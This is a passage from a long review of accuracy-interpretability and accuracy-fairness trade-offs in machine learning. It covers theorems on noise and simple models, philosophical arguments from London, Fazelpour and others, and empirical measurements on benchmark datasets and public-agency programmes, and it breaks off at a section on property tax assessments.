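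Noise can narrow the gap in error between a complex model and a simple one. If chance flips each outcome with probability $\rho$, a model with error $e$ ends up with error $e+\rho(1-2e)$. When $\rho$ is 20%, a complex model's error rises from 10% to 26% and a simple model's from 14% to 28.4%, so the gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.4. A developer who tolerates up to 3 points of extra error could then use the simple model, which the original gap ruled out.

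The researchers describe a different route, which has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's loss vary more from case to case. For the complex model above, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. Higher variance loosens the guarantee that a model's error on new cases will be close to its training error, so overfitting becomes more likely.
3. An analyst who tests models on held-out data notices the overfitting and switches to a simpler class.
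4. In the simpler class a larger share of the models is accurate, because extra complexity adds bad models faster than good ones. Some of the accurate ones may be simpler still.

They proved the fourth step for decision trees under certain assumptions and observed it in 19 datasets. When they added noise to four datasets, shallower trees did best on held-out data. They say the evidence linking noise to the number of accurate models is mostly experimental.

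The second and third steps concern estimation error, so they matter less as the dataset grows. The gap narrows regardless of the amount of data, but what this means depends on the source of the noise. If the outcome itself is uncertain, the gap really is 2.4 points. Semenova and colleagues also mention clerical errors, which can hide a trade-off as well as create one. If clerks recorded the wrong outcome for 20% of borrowers, the complex model still makes 4 fewer mistakes per hundred people on the true outcomes, but the faulty records hide part of this advantage.

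### Rudin's reply to Breiman

Breiman named the Rashomon effect. In her 2025 reply, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Cynthia Rudin argues that this effect removes his dilemma, because a problem with a large set of accurate models generally has no trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. She suggests that Breiman saw one because he was thinking of only two kinds of simple model.

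If a linear model includes age, its score has to rise or fall with age at a constant rate. The risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, so a straight line fits it badly. A generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each variable, can follow that shape and still be drawn on a sheet of paper.

The other was the kind of tree that Breiman's 1984 algorithm, CART, produces. CART builds a tree by rules of thumb rather than searching for the best tree overall. Rudin argues that Breiman mistook the limits of CART for limits of decision trees in general, though she grants that he could hardly have done better on the computers of the time.

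Dziugaite and colleagues distinguish approximation error from optimization error. A linear model of reoffending has a high approximation error, which only a richer class of models can fix. CART's shortfall is optimization error, which arises when an algorithm fails to find the model that fits the training data best. A better search can remove it without loosening the interpretability constraint.

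Rudin limits her argument to noisy problems, and her examples are tables of records about loans, health and crime. Recognising objects in photographs involves little noise, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. She accepts that extremely complex neural networks dominate in images and language. One possible reason comes from the theory of estimation error. When a class contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error can shrink in inverse proportion to the amount of data, rather than to the square root of that amount. If the full class contains such a model and the interpretable class does not, the interpretable class has a less accurate best model and may also lose its usual advantage in estimation.

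Besides noise, it matters how easy the categories are to tell apart. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, note that almost any method does well on a standard set of low-noise images of handwritten digits, because the different digits are easy to distinguish.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off. A single accurate and interpretable model is enough to prove this. She also made the stronger claim that most noisy tabular problems have no trade-off, which depends on how often the theorems' conditions hold and can only be settled by measurement.

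### The cost of finding simple models

Requiring a model to be simple can make an accurate one much harder to find, even when the requirement doesn't lower the best achievable accuracy. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example using rules with three alternatives, such as "approve if (A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)", where each letter is a yes-or-no feature. Even when some rule of this form fits the data perfectly, no algorithm can reliably find one in a reasonable time as the number of features grows, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

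An algorithm can learn the rule efficiently if the developer accepts it in a longer form, as a list of conditions that must all hold. The rule above becomes eight conditions, beginning "(A or C or E) and (A or C or F)". With 20 features, the algorithm has to consider up to 64,000 possible conditions, and the resulting list may be too long for anyone to read. Lists like this can express more rules than the short form can, so learning them may also take more training data.

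In practice, researchers often look for the model $f$ that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{size}(f).$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when doing so removes at least one percentage point of error. Rudin says that checking every possible rule list might take until the end of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS, an algorithm she helped develop, uses theorems to eliminate most of the lists in advance. On the Broward County records, it found the best list, which had three rules, in under a minute. Rudin and colleagues report finding a seven-leaf tree for a set of credit records in 8.1 seconds.

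The greater difficulty may be finding the expertise to build interpretable models. Rudin writes that domain experts have to decide what counts as interpretable in their field and construct meaningful features, and that many organisations lack analysts trained to build such models. A hospital without these analysts may face a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that a better-staffed one could avoid. Its choice is then partly about how much to spend on analysts, and Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions their time costs less than a flawed model.

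### From a simple model to one that people understand

The theorems define simplicity mathematically. In some of Semenova and colleagues' results, "simpler" means only that the model comes from a smaller class, and in their artificial case that class is a random selection of models. So even if a theorem guarantees that some accurate model belongs to a smaller class, a loan officer might not be able to follow that model.

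The guarantee is more useful with a more specific constraint, such as trees with at most seven leaves. But whether people understand a seven-leaf tree depends on who they are and what its features mean. Dziugaite and colleagues assume that every model is either interpretable or not, and they acknowledge that this doesn't allow for disagreement about which models are interpretable.

They also assume that nobody uses the training data to decide which models are interpretable. In practice, users often decide this after seeing a trained model. Rudin and colleagues report that users are rarely satisfied with the first interpretable model, because they can see flaws in it. They recommend computing all the accurate models of a simple kind and letting users browse them, and they show an interactive display of the 1,365 best small trees for the COMPAS data. The statistical guarantee still holds after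 browsing if the developer fixed the class of small trees in advance, because a bound that covers every tree in the class also covers whichever one the users pick.

Having more accurate models to choose from makes it more likely that one will suit its users, but not if they all share a flaw. This could happen at the hospital whose records made asthma appear to protect patients from dying of pneumonia. If enough of its patients had asthma, every model that is accurate on those records will rate asthma patients as low-risk, and doctors who know better will reject all of these models. A model the doctors would accept would be less accurate on the records, but that is no reason to think it would serve patients worse.

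Users may also understand a model without learning much about the people it describes. Rudin and colleagues compared models of about equal accuracy on the credit records and found that they relied on different variables. Scrambling one measure of revolving debt raised the loss of a logistic regression by 23% but did not change the loss of an interpretable additive model. A bank could truthfully explain either model to applicants, but they would get different reasons for the same refusal depending on which model the bank used.

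### When a simpler rule is less fair

People often want interpretable models because they hope for fairer decisions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that simplification can work against this aim. In their model, an institution ranks applicants and admits them from the top down. Two applicants who differ only in group membership will do equally well, but fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the features that predict success. A simple rule puts applicants who share certain features into one category and gives them all the category's average score.

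The researchers judge a rule by its efficiency, which is the average quality of the people admitted, and its equity, which is the share of them from the disadvantaged group. They show that every simple rule has an alternative that is at least as good on both measures no matter how many people the institution admits, and better on both for some numbers of people admitted.

They give the example of a college that stops reading application essays. With invented numbers, suppose the college has 100 applicants from an advantaged group A and 100 from a disadvantaged group D:

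| Grades and essay | Chance of graduating | Applicants in A | Applicants in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| High grades, strong essay | 90% | 40 | 10 |
| High grades, weak essay | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Low grades, strong essay | 50% | 20 | 30 |
| Low grades, weak essay | 20% | 10 | 40 |

The college has 50 places. If it looks only at grades, it has to pick at random among the 100 applicants with high grades.

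| Rule | Expected to graduate | Share from D |
|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 75.0% | 30% |
| First the 10 from D with high grades and strong essays, then grades only | 76.7% | 38% |
| Grades and group membership | 77.1% | 0% |
| Grades and essays for everyone | 90.0% | 20% |

The second rule beats the first on both measures, because the first gives strong writers in group D no way to stand out. It does this by treating the groups differently, which the law may not allow in some settings. Reading everyone's essays admits far more people who will graduate but lowers the share from group D. The theorem therefore shows only that a simple rule is never the best available compromise between these two measures, not that more complex rules are always fairer.

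The third rule illustrates a second theorem. A college that reads essays gains nothing from knowing an applicant's group, but once it stops reading them, group membership helps predict how good the essay would have been. Among applicants with high grades, 77% of group A and 70% of group D would graduate, so a college that cares only about graduation has a reason to prefer group A. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial gaps in callbacks widened after local laws barred employers from asking about criminal records.

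The result has limits. Equity here means the share of places that go to group D, and other measures of fairness could give different answers. The researchers also note that simplification is only one way to make a model interpretable. The result also assumes that the institution starts with a true and complete account of how well each applicant will do, which no real institution has. Rudin and colleagues argue that people should expect to lose accuracy when they approximate a function that is already fixed, but may not when they learn from noisy outcomes.

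That reply is relevant to how large the problem is. Knowing an applicant's group can never recover more than simplification lost, because it adds nothing when the college has all the other information. In the example, ignoring essays lowers the expected graduation rate by 15 points, and using group membership recovers 2.1 of them. If essays had barely predicted graduation, the college would have had almost no reason to consider group membership. When a simple model is nearly as accurate as the best complex one, simplification therefore creates only a small incentive to discriminate.

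## Philosophical arguments about whether the trade-offs are value conflicts

Theorems can show that a constraint lowers a model's measured accuracy. Whether that loss matters, and whether the constraint achieves anything valuable, depends on what the measurements represent. People who treat the trade-offs as conflicts of values often skip these questions and choose a model based on how they rank the values.

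### From ranking values to choosing models

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, mostly argue that regulators should not require post-hoc explanations of medical AI, because these give doctors a false sense of understanding. They also discuss when a hospital should use a model that is interpretable from the start. For a neural network that detects irregular heart rhythms, they think accuracy matters a lot and understanding matters less. But if a hospital uses predictions of kidney damage to ration dialysis machines, they think it should have clear rules that people can know in advance, because rationing raises questions of justice. If an interpretable model is less accurate, they call the lost accuracy "the price we pay for procedural fairness".

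Fazelpour cites this passage as an example of direct correspondence, because it turns a judgement about values directly into a choice of model. The label does not fit everything Babic and colleagues say, because they also want regulators to judge a device by how well it performs when its intended users work with it, which is a test at the system level.

Computer scientists often present the trade-off between accuracy and fairness as a menu of options. In Fazelpour's account, Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth think formal tools should guide deliberation by mapping the Pareto frontier between the two, from which decision-makers then choose. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) builds such a menu for lending by plotting each decision rule's fairness between men and women against its expected benefit. It picks out a few rules that score well on fairness and still make the bank a profit.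 The plot is meant to focus discussion on "necessary" sacrifices and to eliminate rules that others beat on both scores. The plot doesn't provide a principle for choosing among the rest, and it assumes that the people involved already agree on how to measure benefit and fairness.

Eliminating rules that do worse than another on some measure and better on none is useful whatever one thinks about values. But the remaining options include only rules that somebody thought to build, and their scores depend on which measures were chosen. Fazelpour objects to the division of labour that comes with this approach, in which philosophers or the public rank the values and engineers find the matching model. This leaves nobody responsible for checking whether the scores represent the values.

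### Accuracy before explanation in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often have good reason to use accurate models that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed this was false. London concludes that doctors should trust a treatment or model because tests show it works. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that patients gain something to offset the extra errors.

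London favors accuracy over interpretability only in fields where people understand causes poorly. He accepts that in others, such as structural engineering, explanations can justify trust. He also argues that a high score on held-out records is not enough, and that developers should validate a model on several datasets, restrict it to the tasks for which they have validated it, and test it against standard care on outcomes that matter to patients.

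London also reads the pneumonia model differently from Lipton. He points out that its low risk scores for patients with asthma were correct under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use them to predict who would die *without* intensive treatment. He thinks interpretability could make this mistake more likely, because people who can read a model's associations may take them for causes.

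Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, agrees that researchers should judge models by patients' outcomes but doubts that trials can establish as much for models as they do for drugs. If a trial includes all the relevant kinds of patient, a drug's measured effect often carries over to ordinary practice, but a model's accuracy can fall even at another hospital in the same city because the cameras, the patients or the way staff label data differ. Grote mentions a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images from a poorly lit hospital in Thailand.

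Grote also objects that London leaves doctors with little to do except defer to the model. When a doctor's judgment about a patient with a rare disease differs from the model's output, the model's average accuracy does not show which is right. A doctor who knows which features the model used can at least check them against medical knowledge.

London can partly answer the point about trials, since he already asks for tests on varied data and audits after deployment. The point about deference is harder for him to answer. A trial would show how well doctors perform when they work with an opaque model. If they performed badly because they could not tell when to overrule it, a more interpretable model might solve the problem, even if it were less accurate on its own.

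Grote's defence of interpretability is conditional too. He says transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new settings, and he doubts that very simple models are feasible for much of medicine. He prefers neural networks with interpretable parts, such as one that examines mammograms using a form of radiologists' case-based reasoning. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) also defends interpretability in medicine against the charge of lethal prejudice.

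In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) doubts that the "black box problem" is as real or as important as most people think. She argues that "interpretability" and similar words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so they are of little help in solving the problems that led people to use them. Naming the problem directly is often clearer. A hospital that worries about bias, for instance, can compare a model's error rates across groups without being able to read the model. If that comparison is enough, concern about bias gives the hospital no reason to give up accuracy for readability.

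### Fazelpour's three considerations

Fazelpour, in a paper accepted by the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, grants that constraints sometimes lower measured accuracy. The dispute is over what this implies about values. Fazelpour draws on earlier work such as *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), which argued that technical fixes for unfairness can be ineffective or even dangerously misguided when their designers abstract away the surrounding society.

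A model's accuracy may be a poor measure of what an institution cares about. If a hospital trains a model to predict spending when it wants to predict medical need, the model will do worst for groups whose spending is low relative to their needs. A parity constraint may then reduce the model's accuracy in predicting spending without reducing its accuracy in predicting need. Fazelpour recommends treating such a trade-off as a reason to inspect the label before debating how much accuracy to give up.

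Measures of interpretability can fail in a similar way. Fazelpour cites a study in which people lost trust in predictions after learning that they came from a simple decision tree. An institution that chose the tree to win people's trust would have given up accuracy without gaining that trust. Even when interpretability helps, something else may help more, and Fazelpour credits London with pointing out such alternatives.

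This consideration undermines two assumptions needed to infer a value conflict from a lower score: that measured accuracy reflects what decision-makers value, and that the constraint reflects fairness or understanding. But even if the hospital had a good measure of need, parity might still lower accuracy, perhaps by more than before.

Many models advise people who make the final decision. Fazelpour compares this to research on teams, which finds that a group's performance does not depend strongly on its members' individual ability. Members can correct each other if they have different strengths rather than the same weaknesses.

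Suppose an opaque model is right about 90 patients out of 100. The doctor cannot tell which 10 predictions are wrong, so she follows every prediction and is also right about 90. A more readable model is right about only 86 patients, but the doctor corrects 9 of its 14 mistakes. She also wrongly overrules 2 of its correct predictions, so she is right about 93 patients, more than with the more accurate model. If she had corrected only 3 of the mistakes, she would have been right about 87, and the hospital would have done better with the opaque model.

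Fairness can also change when a model becomes part of a larger process. A model with unequal error rates may offset a bias in the people who use it, and several components that each pass a fairness test may fail it when combined. So one cannot infer from a model's properties alone whether the resulting decisions are fair. This argument does not apply where a model decides alone, and elsewhere its strength depends on what users do.

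In the draft paper *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz respond to Fazelpour on this point. They accept that an expert with an interpretable model could outperform a more powerful opaque one, but are cautiously sceptical that existing studies support this well enough. In some of those studies, people with interpretable models made no better decisions or became overconfident. They do not take these results as proof that interpretability is useless, because most participants were not experts, had little incentive to do well and had never used the model before. If Grote and Buchholz are right, neither side can yet rely on this evidence.

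A trade-off measured today may not last. Fazelpour cites research on workplaces in which moving towards equal representation made very homogeneous teams perform worse but improved teams that were already fairly diverse. An employer that gives up some predicted performance for parity might therefore gain more performance later. Retraining raises a similar issue for interpretability. An updated model can be more accurate overall but make new mistakes in cases where staff had rightly relied on it. A slightly less accurate update that still behaves as staff expect may then lead to better decisions over time.

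These examples show that the argument cannot simply assume the effects last, but changes over time can also make matters worse. If a bank achieves parity by lending to people who cannot repay, their defaults damage their credit records and may widen the gap between groups. In that case the bank has given up accuracy without making lending fairer in the long run. For similar reasons, a constraint that requires no sacrifice at first could require a large one later.

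Trade-offs can still arise at the system level, even when we account for composition and dynamics. A hospital that compares whole arrangements of models, staff and training, rather than models alone, can still set a requirement that excludes the arrangement with the most accurate decisions. The same set inequality applies to arrangements as to models. Fazelpour's argument shows that a model's frontier can be a poor guide to the system's frontier, but it does not rule out trade-offs in the system.

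Fazelpour describes several tensions that a focus on models hides. Involving more people in designing and challenging a system can improve decisions, but it can also delay them or undermine the group's cohesion. Variety among the parts of a system lets them correct each other, but too much of it can make the system unstable. Precision can also cause conflict. Members of an admissions committee may agree to look for "good applicants" while meaning different things by it, and settle their differences case by case. A model needs a single definition, and choosing one could reopen a dispute that vagueness had kept under control.

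### Whether parity is what fairness requires

Some people challenge the claim that values conflict more directly, by doubting that parity constraints express fairness at all. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that requiring parity can harm the groups it is supposed to protect. One of their reasons is a statistical problem called infra-marginality. Error rates depend on how risk is spread across a whole group, including people far from the threshold. Groups can therefore have different error rates even when a court knows everyone's risk exactly and applies the same threshold to all.

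For example, suppose a court detains everyone whose risk of offending is at least 50%. In group A, 50 defendants have a 60% risk and 50 have a 10% risk. In group B, 20 have a 60% risk and 80 have a 10% risk. The last row of the table shows what happens if police then arrest another 100 people from group A, each with a 10% risk, and the court releases them all.

| Group | Detained | Detained who would not offend | All who would not offend | False positive rate |
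|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 65 | 31% |
| B | 20 | 8 | 80 | 10% |
| A, after the extra arrests | 50 | 20 | 155 | 13% |

Arresting 100 more people from group A almost closes the gap in false positive rates but helps nobody. The court could also close the gap by using different thresholds, but Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that this could harm members of every group.

On one view, decision-makers should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and treat people with similar risks similarly, so accuracy is often part of what makes a decision fair. Women, for instance, tend to pose a lower risk of future violence than men with similar criminal records, so a score that ignores gender can overstate their risk and lead to needlessly harsh treatment. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason. A bank could also discriminate by judging applicants only on their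 neighbourhood. Its scores might be right on average for each group, but it would turn away creditworthy people in poorer areas. Considering income and credit history as well would make its lending more accurate and fairer.

Corbett-Davies and Goel do not think a single threshold is always right. It can go wrong if the recorded outcome is biased. They also accept that a bank might set different standards for different groups to improve the long-run distribution of wealth, or that a college might do so because diversity benefits all its students. In these cases, a decision-maker could have good reasons to depart from the most accurate rule. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that the usual parity constraints give no guidance on how to depart from it and may make things worse.

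Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, raise the levelling-down objection. Suppose a screening programme detects 90% of cancers in one group and 80% in another. It could achieve parity by ignoring some positive results in the first group until it detects only 80% there too. More people would die, and nobody in the second group would be better off. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that developers who minimise the gap between groups, while keeping as much accuracy as they can, adopt strict egalitarianism by default, usually without defending it.

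They propose *minimum rate constraints* instead. For example, the programme might have to detect at least 85% of cancers in every group. Doing worse for one group would not help it meet this requirement. It would have to find more cancers in the second group, for instance by taking better images or following up weaker signs of disease. Following up weaker signs would cause more false alarms and might lower overall accuracy. This kind of fairness can therefore also have drawbacks, but it benefits patients because more cancers are found.

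An egalitarian could reply that equality has value even when it benefits nobody, or that parity is a duty about how institutions treat people rather than a way of improving outcomes. On either view, the lost accuracy would be a real sacrifice for the sake of fairness, though few people would want to make it in cancer screening. The objection is also weaker when a constraint moves a benefit from one person to another. If a bank makes a fixed number of loans, parity gives some people loans they would not otherwise get.

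Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, raises levelling-down objections to several kinds of parity and proposes that indirect discrimination by algorithms is bad when and because it causes harm. For cases in which somebody has to suffer a harm and the algorithm only changes who, Thomsen argues that the same decision can do more harm to people or groups who are more vulnerable. A refused loan, for example, may hurt someone with no savings more than someone with plenty. On this account, a bank might have reason to favour a disadvantaged group, but how far would depend on the harm, and equal approval rates would be right only by coincidence.

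Sahlgren (2024), in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, connects the tendency to see closing a gap as progress to what political philosophers call ideal theory, which describes a just society and judges existing ones against it. Researchers who use parity as such an ideal treat distance from parity as distance from fairness. But in a society with a history of injustice, making one statistic match what it would be in a just society may leave the injustice in place. Sahlgren thinks ideals are still useful alongside approaches that start from existing injustice, so this is a reason to argue for parity case by case rather than abandon it.

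If fairness does not require parity in some case, then losing accuracy to achieve parity there is not a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The theorem about thresholds still holds, but it describes the accuracy lost by meeting a constraint that nobody has shown to be worth meeting.

### What remains when the data are good

The case for a real conflict is strongest when the outcome is well measured, the options are fixed and the groups differ in risk, because these objections then have least force. In the earlier example, the bank could make only 90 loans, and equal shares meant replacing 15 applicants from group A, who each had a 0.8 chance of repaying, with 15 from group B, who each had a 0.4 chance. If these chances are correct, the bank should expect 6 fewer loans to be repaid, and better records would not change that.

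The remaining choice is partly between competing claims about fairness, not just between accuracy and fairness. The rejected applicants in group A can complain that it was unfair for the bank to pass them over for people half as likely to repay. Applicants in group B can reply that a single standard shuts out most of their group. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) asks whether fairness means giving everyone an equal chance of a benefit or minimising harm to the least advantaged. These two ideas could favour different policies here. Equal approval rates come closer to equal chances, but the bank should expect 9 of the 15 extra borrowers in group B to default, and a default may leave them worse off than a refusal.

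In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) denies that such disputes reflect conflicting principles. Treating similar people similarly and achieving equality between groups can both follow from the same egalitarian view, and Binns thinks they seem to conflict because people apply the measures without asking where the unfairness comes from. If employers have kept group B out of steady jobs, its lower chance of repaying is partly the result of injustice, and the case for correcting it is stronger. The case is weaker if the gap has an innocent cause, such as one group being younger. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review of technical methods, calls the two notions "often conflicting", though it reports that several researchers attribute the conflict to data shaped by existing inequality.

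If the bank knows the source of the gap, it may be able to judge which claim is stronger, but it still has only 90 loans to make, so someone with a reasonable claim will be turned down. Binns may be right that the principles agree, even though the claims of particular people conflict.

Accuracy can also protect people who have no part in the dispute over fairness. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that if the court in Broward County kept detaining 30% of defendants, equal detention rates would increase violent crime by released defendants by 9%. The victims' interest in safety is not just another idea of fairness. If fairness requires equal detention rates, and the court cannot change how many people it detains or how it supervises the rest, then fairness and safety conflict. Fazelpour's argument allows for this case. The weak premise is that fairness requires equal detention rates.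 Corbett-Davies and Goel reject it, and no theorem supports it.

Grote and Buchholz argue that some choices involving interpretability are not genuine trade-offs, even when no model is best in every respect. In their view, a choice is a trade-off only if the two aims cannot both be met and choosing between them is hard. A neural network with built-in medical knowledge may come close to meeting both aims. The choice is easy for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, because its purpose is accurate prediction, scientists can check its predictions by experiment, and nobody yet has a simple theory that would do as well. Grote and Buchholz conclude that people can sometimes settle such choices on scientific grounds, without weighing moral values.

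However, an easy choice can still involve a loss. Scientists who use AlphaFold give up some understanding, even if they are right to do so. And when a model is used to make decisions about people, its purpose is often disputed. Science alone cannot settle whether a hospital's model should only predict kidney damage or also give patients a rule they can inspect and challenge.

The dialysis example is therefore harder to dismiss than most. When interpretability is only a means to something else, other means may work better. But if patients are entitled to know the rule a hospital uses to ration treatment, a readable rule is part of treating them properly, and a more accurate rule that is secret or unintelligible cannot replace it. If the number of machines is fixed and no readable model is as accurate, the hospital would have to give up either accuracy or readability. Even then, accuracy matters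 partly for reasons of fairness, because a less accurate model may lead the hospital to give a machine to someone who needs it less than a patient it turns away.

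## Measurements on benchmark datasets and agency records

Whether a hospital must choose between accuracy and a readable rule depends partly on how accurate its readable models are. The bank's choice depends on how many good loans it would lose by meeting a parity constraint. Researchers have made such measurements using public datasets and the records of agencies that use predictions, and found losses ranging from almost nothing to many percentage points.

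### Fairness penalties on four standard datasets

*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) examines how accuracy varies with fairness on four datasets common in research on fair machine learning. Adult contains census records of 48,842 people, used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS records whether 7,214 defendants reoffended within two years. German Credit labels 1,000 loan applicants as creditworthy or not. MEPS, an American survey of health care, records who had ten or more medical visits in a year.

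On each dataset they trained a small neural network to minimise

$$\text{prediction loss}-\lambda R,$$

where $R$ is a fairness score. In its simplest form, $R$ is the average predicted probability in one group divided by the average in the other, so a value of 1 means parity. When $\lambda$ is 0, fairness has no effect on training, and raising $\lambda$ gives it more weight. The researchers tried eight versions of $R$. Some compare whole groups and others compare pairs of people with similar qualifications, and half of the versions count only people who have the outcome.

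On all four datasets, accuracy generally fell as $R$ rose. On Adult and MEPS it hardly changed under a light penalty and dropped more clearly under a heavy one, which fits Menon and Williamson's proof that each further step towards parity reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before. On MEPS it rose slightly at first, possibly because a light penalty kept the network from fitting quirks of its training data. Accuracy fell further for versions of $R$ that started far from parity.

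The loss also depended on the definition of fairness. Without a penalty, the MEPS network was right about 86.6% of the time. For three versions of $R$, the researchers report the fairest network they found that stayed within 5 percentage points of that figure:

| What $R$ compares | $R$ without a penalty | $R$ with a penalty | Accuracy with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predictions for white and non-white people | 0.50–0.56 | 0.96 | 84.6% |
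| The same, among people who had many visits | 0.55–0.71 | 0.98 | 86.0% |
| Matched pairs who had many visits and similar physical health | 0.55–0.71 | 0.91 | 82.3% |

(The ranges in the second column cover several related versions of $R$.) The loss is roughly half a point under one definition of fairness and more than four points under another, so the loss on this dataset depends on which definition is used.

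The COMPAS results need more caution because the network, without a penalty, was right 96.6% of the time. That is implausibly high for a prediction of whether people will reoffend, and the paper does not explain it. One possible cause is leakage, in which a feature contains information from after the prediction, such as a later criminal charge. A court does not have that information when it decides, so a curve drawn from leaky data would not describe any choice that a court faces.

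Datasets like these are useful for comparing methods because everyone can test on the same records. Results on them also confirm that the losses in the theorems occur in practice, with limited data and imperfect training. But they are a poor guide to how large the loss would be for a real institution. No agency needs to predict from a census who earns more than $50,000, so nobody can say how much harm a mistake on Adult would do. Overall accuracy counts all mistakes equally and puts no limit on how many people the model selects, whereas most programmes have a budget. The number of medical visits is an imperfect measure of need because it also depends on access to care.

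Measurements on small datasets are noisy. Rahman and colleagues describe the curves for German Credit, which has 1,000 applicants, as erratic. With a test set of 200 of those applicants, a measured accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, which is larger than many of the accuracy losses researchers want to detect.

### Programmes with few places

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) began by assuming they would find a trade-off. They studied four problems from programmes that can help only a limited number of people or inspect a limited number of buildings. Three came from their own work with government agencies, and they built the fourth from public data so that others could reproduce it.

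| Programme | Predicted outcome | Places | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 500 | 12% | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Safety violation within a year | 500 | 43% | Poorer and richer neighbourhoods |
| Support for students, El Salvador | Not returning to school next year | 10,000 | 25% | Students too old for their grade, and others |
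| Advice on teachers' crowdfunding requests, United States | Request not fully funded within four months | 1,000 | 24% | Schools with more and less poverty |

They measured accuracy as precision, the share of selected cases that had the predicted outcome. For fairness, they compared true positive rates (recall) across groups, because they considered missing someone in need the worst mistake for programmes that offer help. Equal recall means that people in need have the same chance of being reached whichever group they belong to.

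The researchers trained many models on past records and tested each one on a later period. They ranked people by score within each group, then filled all the places from the top of each list so that recall was equal across groups. This gave each group its own threshold and a fixed number of places. Whether an agency may lawfully do this by race is a separate question. The researchers then retrained the models on newer data and applied the same division of places to a still later period, to test whether an adjustment chosen on old records still works on new people, as it would have to in a real programme.

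Before the adjustment, the disparities in recall ranged from 50% in Johnson County, in favour of white residents, to 250% in El Salvador. The adjustment greatly reduced the disparities, and precision changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any problem. In one test on the Johnson County data, precision fell by an average of 0.06 points across all the models. Every unadjusted model in that test had a significant disparity, so the county could not have avoided one by picking the fairest of them.

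None of the changes in precision was statistically significant, but this alone is weak evidence, because the researchers had only five to ten periods per problem and could have missed a small loss. The small size of the measured changes is more informative. But 1 percentage point of precision would still amount to 5 people in Johnson County and 100 students in El Salvador, and someone has to judge whether that is negligible.

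The result is consistent with the theorem about thresholds, because a constraint lowers precision only slightly if it changes few decisions or only swaps people with similar probabilities. Suppose the outreach programme moves 50 of its 500 places from people with a 50% chance of a jail booking to people with a 45% chance. On average, it would reach 2.5 fewer people who would be booked, so its precision would fall by half a percentage point. In the loan example with a cap of 90 loans, the applicants who changed places had much larger differences in probability, and the bank's precision fell from 80% to about 73%.

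Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons why their programmes resemble the outreach example more than the bank. When places are few, the threshold is high and many people just above and just below it have the outcome, so moving a few places changes recall a lot. A programme with more places reaches further down the list, where each extra place adds less recall, so it would have to move more places to close the same gap. The loss should also be larger if the features predict the outcome much better for one group than for another.

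They present these explanations as hypotheses. When they varied the number of places in the Johnson County data, precision was nearly the same with and without the adjustment at every size they tried. The larger losses they expect with more places therefore did not appear in that range.

The loss of precision also depends on the fairness criterion. When base rates differ, even perfect predictions violate selection parity but not equal recall, so a programme that had to offer places to the same share of each group might lose more precision. A court that detains 30% of defendants and worries about jailing people who would not have offended faces a different problem. These results therefore do not contradict the much larger losses estimated for Broward County.

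More elaborate methods did no better. Choosing the best model for each group separately was less effective at closing the gap for Hispanic residents, who made up about 11% of the Johnson County data. The researchers' explanation is that a model chosen for its results on so few people often did well by chance. They also tested a published method that builds a constraint on error rates into training. When they selected the 500 people with the highest scores, the constrained model was no fairer than an ordinary one. The method enforces parity for the classifier's own yes-or-no decisions, but the programme used a different cut-off, set by its budget.

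Four problems are too few to show how common small losses are, especially since the researchers took three of them from their own projects. Rodolfa and colleagues reasonably call them counterexamples to the assumption that the trade-off is large. They also measured everything against recorded outcomes. A jail booking is an imperfect sign that someone would benefit from mental health care, so equal recall for bookings does not guarantee equal access to care for people who are ill.

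### Property taxes

In property taxation, accuracy and fairness often improve together. American counties estimate what each home is worth and tax the owner in proportion. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* compares these assessments with the prices in 26 million home sales between 2018 and 2023, covering 95% of counties. In 98% of counties, the assessments were regressive, meaning cheaper homes were assessed at a higher share of their sale price than expensive ones.

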